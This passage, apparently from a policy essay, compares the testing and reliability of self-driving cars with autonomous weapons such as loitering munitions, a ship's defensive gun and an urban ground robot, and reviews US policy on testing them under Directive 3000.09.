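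Dirt and damage add to the difficulty on a battlefield. A self-driving taxi can return to a depot to have its lenses cleaned, but a ground robot has to keep working in smoke and brick dust, perhaps with a cracked camera, and it may have learned from clean images.

Lack of feedback is usually the strongest reason for pessimism about weapons, since few of them fire often. By the rule of three, a weapon would need 3,000 engagements without a wrong target before anyone could be 95 percent confident that its error rate was below one in 1,000, and the Patriots had only 11 engagements in the 2003 campaign.

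Small drones are an exception to the scarcity of data. CSIS reports that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of them a month. Training a program on video from that many flights could make it much better at reaching a target, but would help less with choosing one. Waymo learns of its mistakes from police, passengers and cameras on school buses. After a drone hits a truck behind enemy lines, its operators may have a last picture of the truck, but they get no report of who was driving it.

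The ship's crew could gather some of the evidence safely by turning off the gun's firing circuit and recording every aircraft it would have shot at during months of ordinary sailing. Car companies collect data in a similar way. If 10,000 harmless aircraft passed without a false alarm, the rule of three would put the false-alarm rate below three in 10,000 for that kind of traffic. The test would not show what the gun does in a battle, when damaged allied aircraft return on odd courses.

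### Opponents and lost links

Rare faults matter much more in all three weapons when an enemy can trigger them on purpose, and how much more depends on what the enemy can fake or hide. A missile has to fly fast toward the ship to hit it, which is hard to disguise, although an attacker can send decoys or more missiles than the gun can handle. Against a munition that homes in on radar, the enemy can switch the radar off or put a cheap transmitter beside a clinic to draw the munition there. In a town, a fighter can hide a rifle under a coat.

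Losing the radio link has a more mixed effect. Nobody in an office can brake for a car in the last second before a crash, and Waymo's low crash rate must be largely due to its software. So Cummings goes too far when she argues that self-driving cars are a myth because every company relies on remote staff. But the cars do need people when they are stuck, and they operate where the phone network works, whereas weapon designers have to expect jamming.

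Jamming strengthens the case for making remotely piloted drones autonomous, as the Ukrainian results with terminal guidance suggest. But a drone that can finish the flight alone will also continue towards a wrong target, because jamming prevents the person who might have noticed the mistake from stopping it. Jamming therefore makes autonomous drones compare better with self-driving cars on hits, but worse on the number of people attacked by mistake. It has little effect on a ship's gun, because the gun's supervisors are on board.

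### Whether the machine can safely do nothing

When its system is uncertain, a car can stop and a weapon can hold fire. But the dragging in San Francisco and the blocked junctions show that stopping a car safely and out of the way is not simple.

A loitering munition that is unsure of its target often has a better default than a car does, because over open country it can fly on or come down where nobody is. Scharre recounts an attack in Serbia on April 17, 1999, in which the crew of an American F-15E were steering a weapon by its camera toward a suspected radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed no identifiable radar. Software could also be made to divert when it is unsure, though this would lose the munition and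 might leave a working radar in place.

Holding fire is far more dangerous for a ship. If a missile travels at 300 metres per second and the radar first picks it up 15 kilometres away, the crew have 50 seconds. The firing rule used earlier gives very different thresholds for the munition and the ship's gun. If a mistaken attack is 20 times as harmful as a missed target, which might be true of the munition, it should attack only when the probability that the target is real is above 95 percent. If the two harms are equal, as they might be when a ship with hundreds aboard faces either a missile or an airliner, the gun should fire at any probability above 50 percent. The gun's designers therefore have good reason to accept more false alarms, even though the crew have very little time to catch them.

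The robot in a town has no life to protect, so its designers could make it hold fire until someone shot at it. This advantage over a soldier shrinks if a platoon is relying on the robot for cover, because the soldiers are at risk while it waits.

A rule to hold fire when in doubt works only if the machine's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. The Air Force's experimental target program assigned high confidence to its wrong answers, so the rule would not have stopped it. The officer in the F-15E, by contrast, noticed a steeple that he had not been looking for.

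### Categories that a sensor cannot see

With enough examples and a clear view, a network can learn the shapes of pedestrians and cyclists. Missiles and military radars are also easy to define physically, missiles by their speed and course and radars by their signals. For these targets, the record of self-driving cars is a reasonable guide, and better sensors should help.

A person's protection under the laws of war can change without any change in their outline. A civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses protection while doing so, and a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight gains it. A man with a rifle near a checkpoint could be a fighter, a policeman or a farmer guarding his sheep. To decide, an observer may need to know what he did ten minutes ago or what is normal in that village, which even a perfect camera would not supply.

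Driving has a mild version of this problem. A school bus looks the same whether or not children are crossing, but its flashing lights change what other drivers must do. Waymo's cars kept responding wrongly to this signal after a fix, even though the law prescribes it and every bus uses the same one. Civilians in a war carry no standard signal, so the road cases probably understate how hard it is to recognize them, most of all for the robot in a town.

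The loitering munition falls in between. It can recognise a radar without assessing the danger to people nearby, but the attack may still be unlawful if the radar stands beside a full apartment block. Scharre explains that a person launching a HARM can weigh that danger for the particular target, whereas someone launching a Harpy, which is a loitering munition, can only weigh it for radars in the area in general.

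### What US policy requires of testing

The Pentagon's main rule on these weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), unless a revision ordered in 2026 has replaced it. The directive requires developers to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses practicable countermeasures. They must also show that it stays within the time and area its commander intended, or else breaks off the attack or asks an operator for input. Testers must examine the system again after it is changed.

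On paper, the directive already covers several of the ways a battlefield is harder than a road. The 2012 version also listed degraded communications and enemy cyber attacks among the causes of failure, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. But the directive doesn't set a minimum number of trials or a maximum rate of wrong targets.

Senior officials must also review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Supervised guns that protect a crewed ship and fire only at objects such as missiles are exempt from this review but not from testing. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The directive does not forbid any particular weapon, as the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters in 2023, and it does not cover early science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense.

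The rules also depend on how the Pentagon classifies a weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, observes that some weapons that can run fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because policy tells operators to use them that way. That distinction is fragile. With the Patriot, for example, the Army came to rely on an automatic mode it had first advised against. If testers concentrate on the supervised mode, a commander who switches to the autonomous mode in an emergency will be relying on a mode that nobody has properly tested.

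On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews of it. Tan found the update still pending in late July. LexBlog's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026) reports that the memorandum also calls for tests of AI systems' security and reliability. A proposed Senate bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), would write planning and oversight procedures for autonomous weapons into law and make it policy to use autonomy as widely as practicable.

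The Pentagon is hurrying to set up a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which should be ready for initial operations by October 1, 2027, according to a memo described by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Cummings writes that the US government has sharply cut the staff who test and evaluate AI. CSIS argues that waiting is dangerous too, because Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine. It wants American forces to experiment in their own exercises now. Cummings and CSIS differ in how much they trust the technology, but both want more trials with real machines.

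The driving record supports that request but also shows its limits. Uber staged jaywalking on a closed track, yet its software still didn't account for it well enough. Staff at a test range can stage only the surprises they think of, and an army cannot test an armed robot over a million miles in an inhabited town.

Software updates add to the testing needed. Waymo's trouble with school buses began with a new release, which supports the directive's rule that systems be tested again after changes. But in a war of jamming and counter-jamming, engineers may need to change the software every month. To show each time that fewer than one engagement in 1,000 goes wrong, they would need to run about 100 trials a day without a failure. An army might manage that with cheap drones and dummy targets, but probably not with interceptor missiles.
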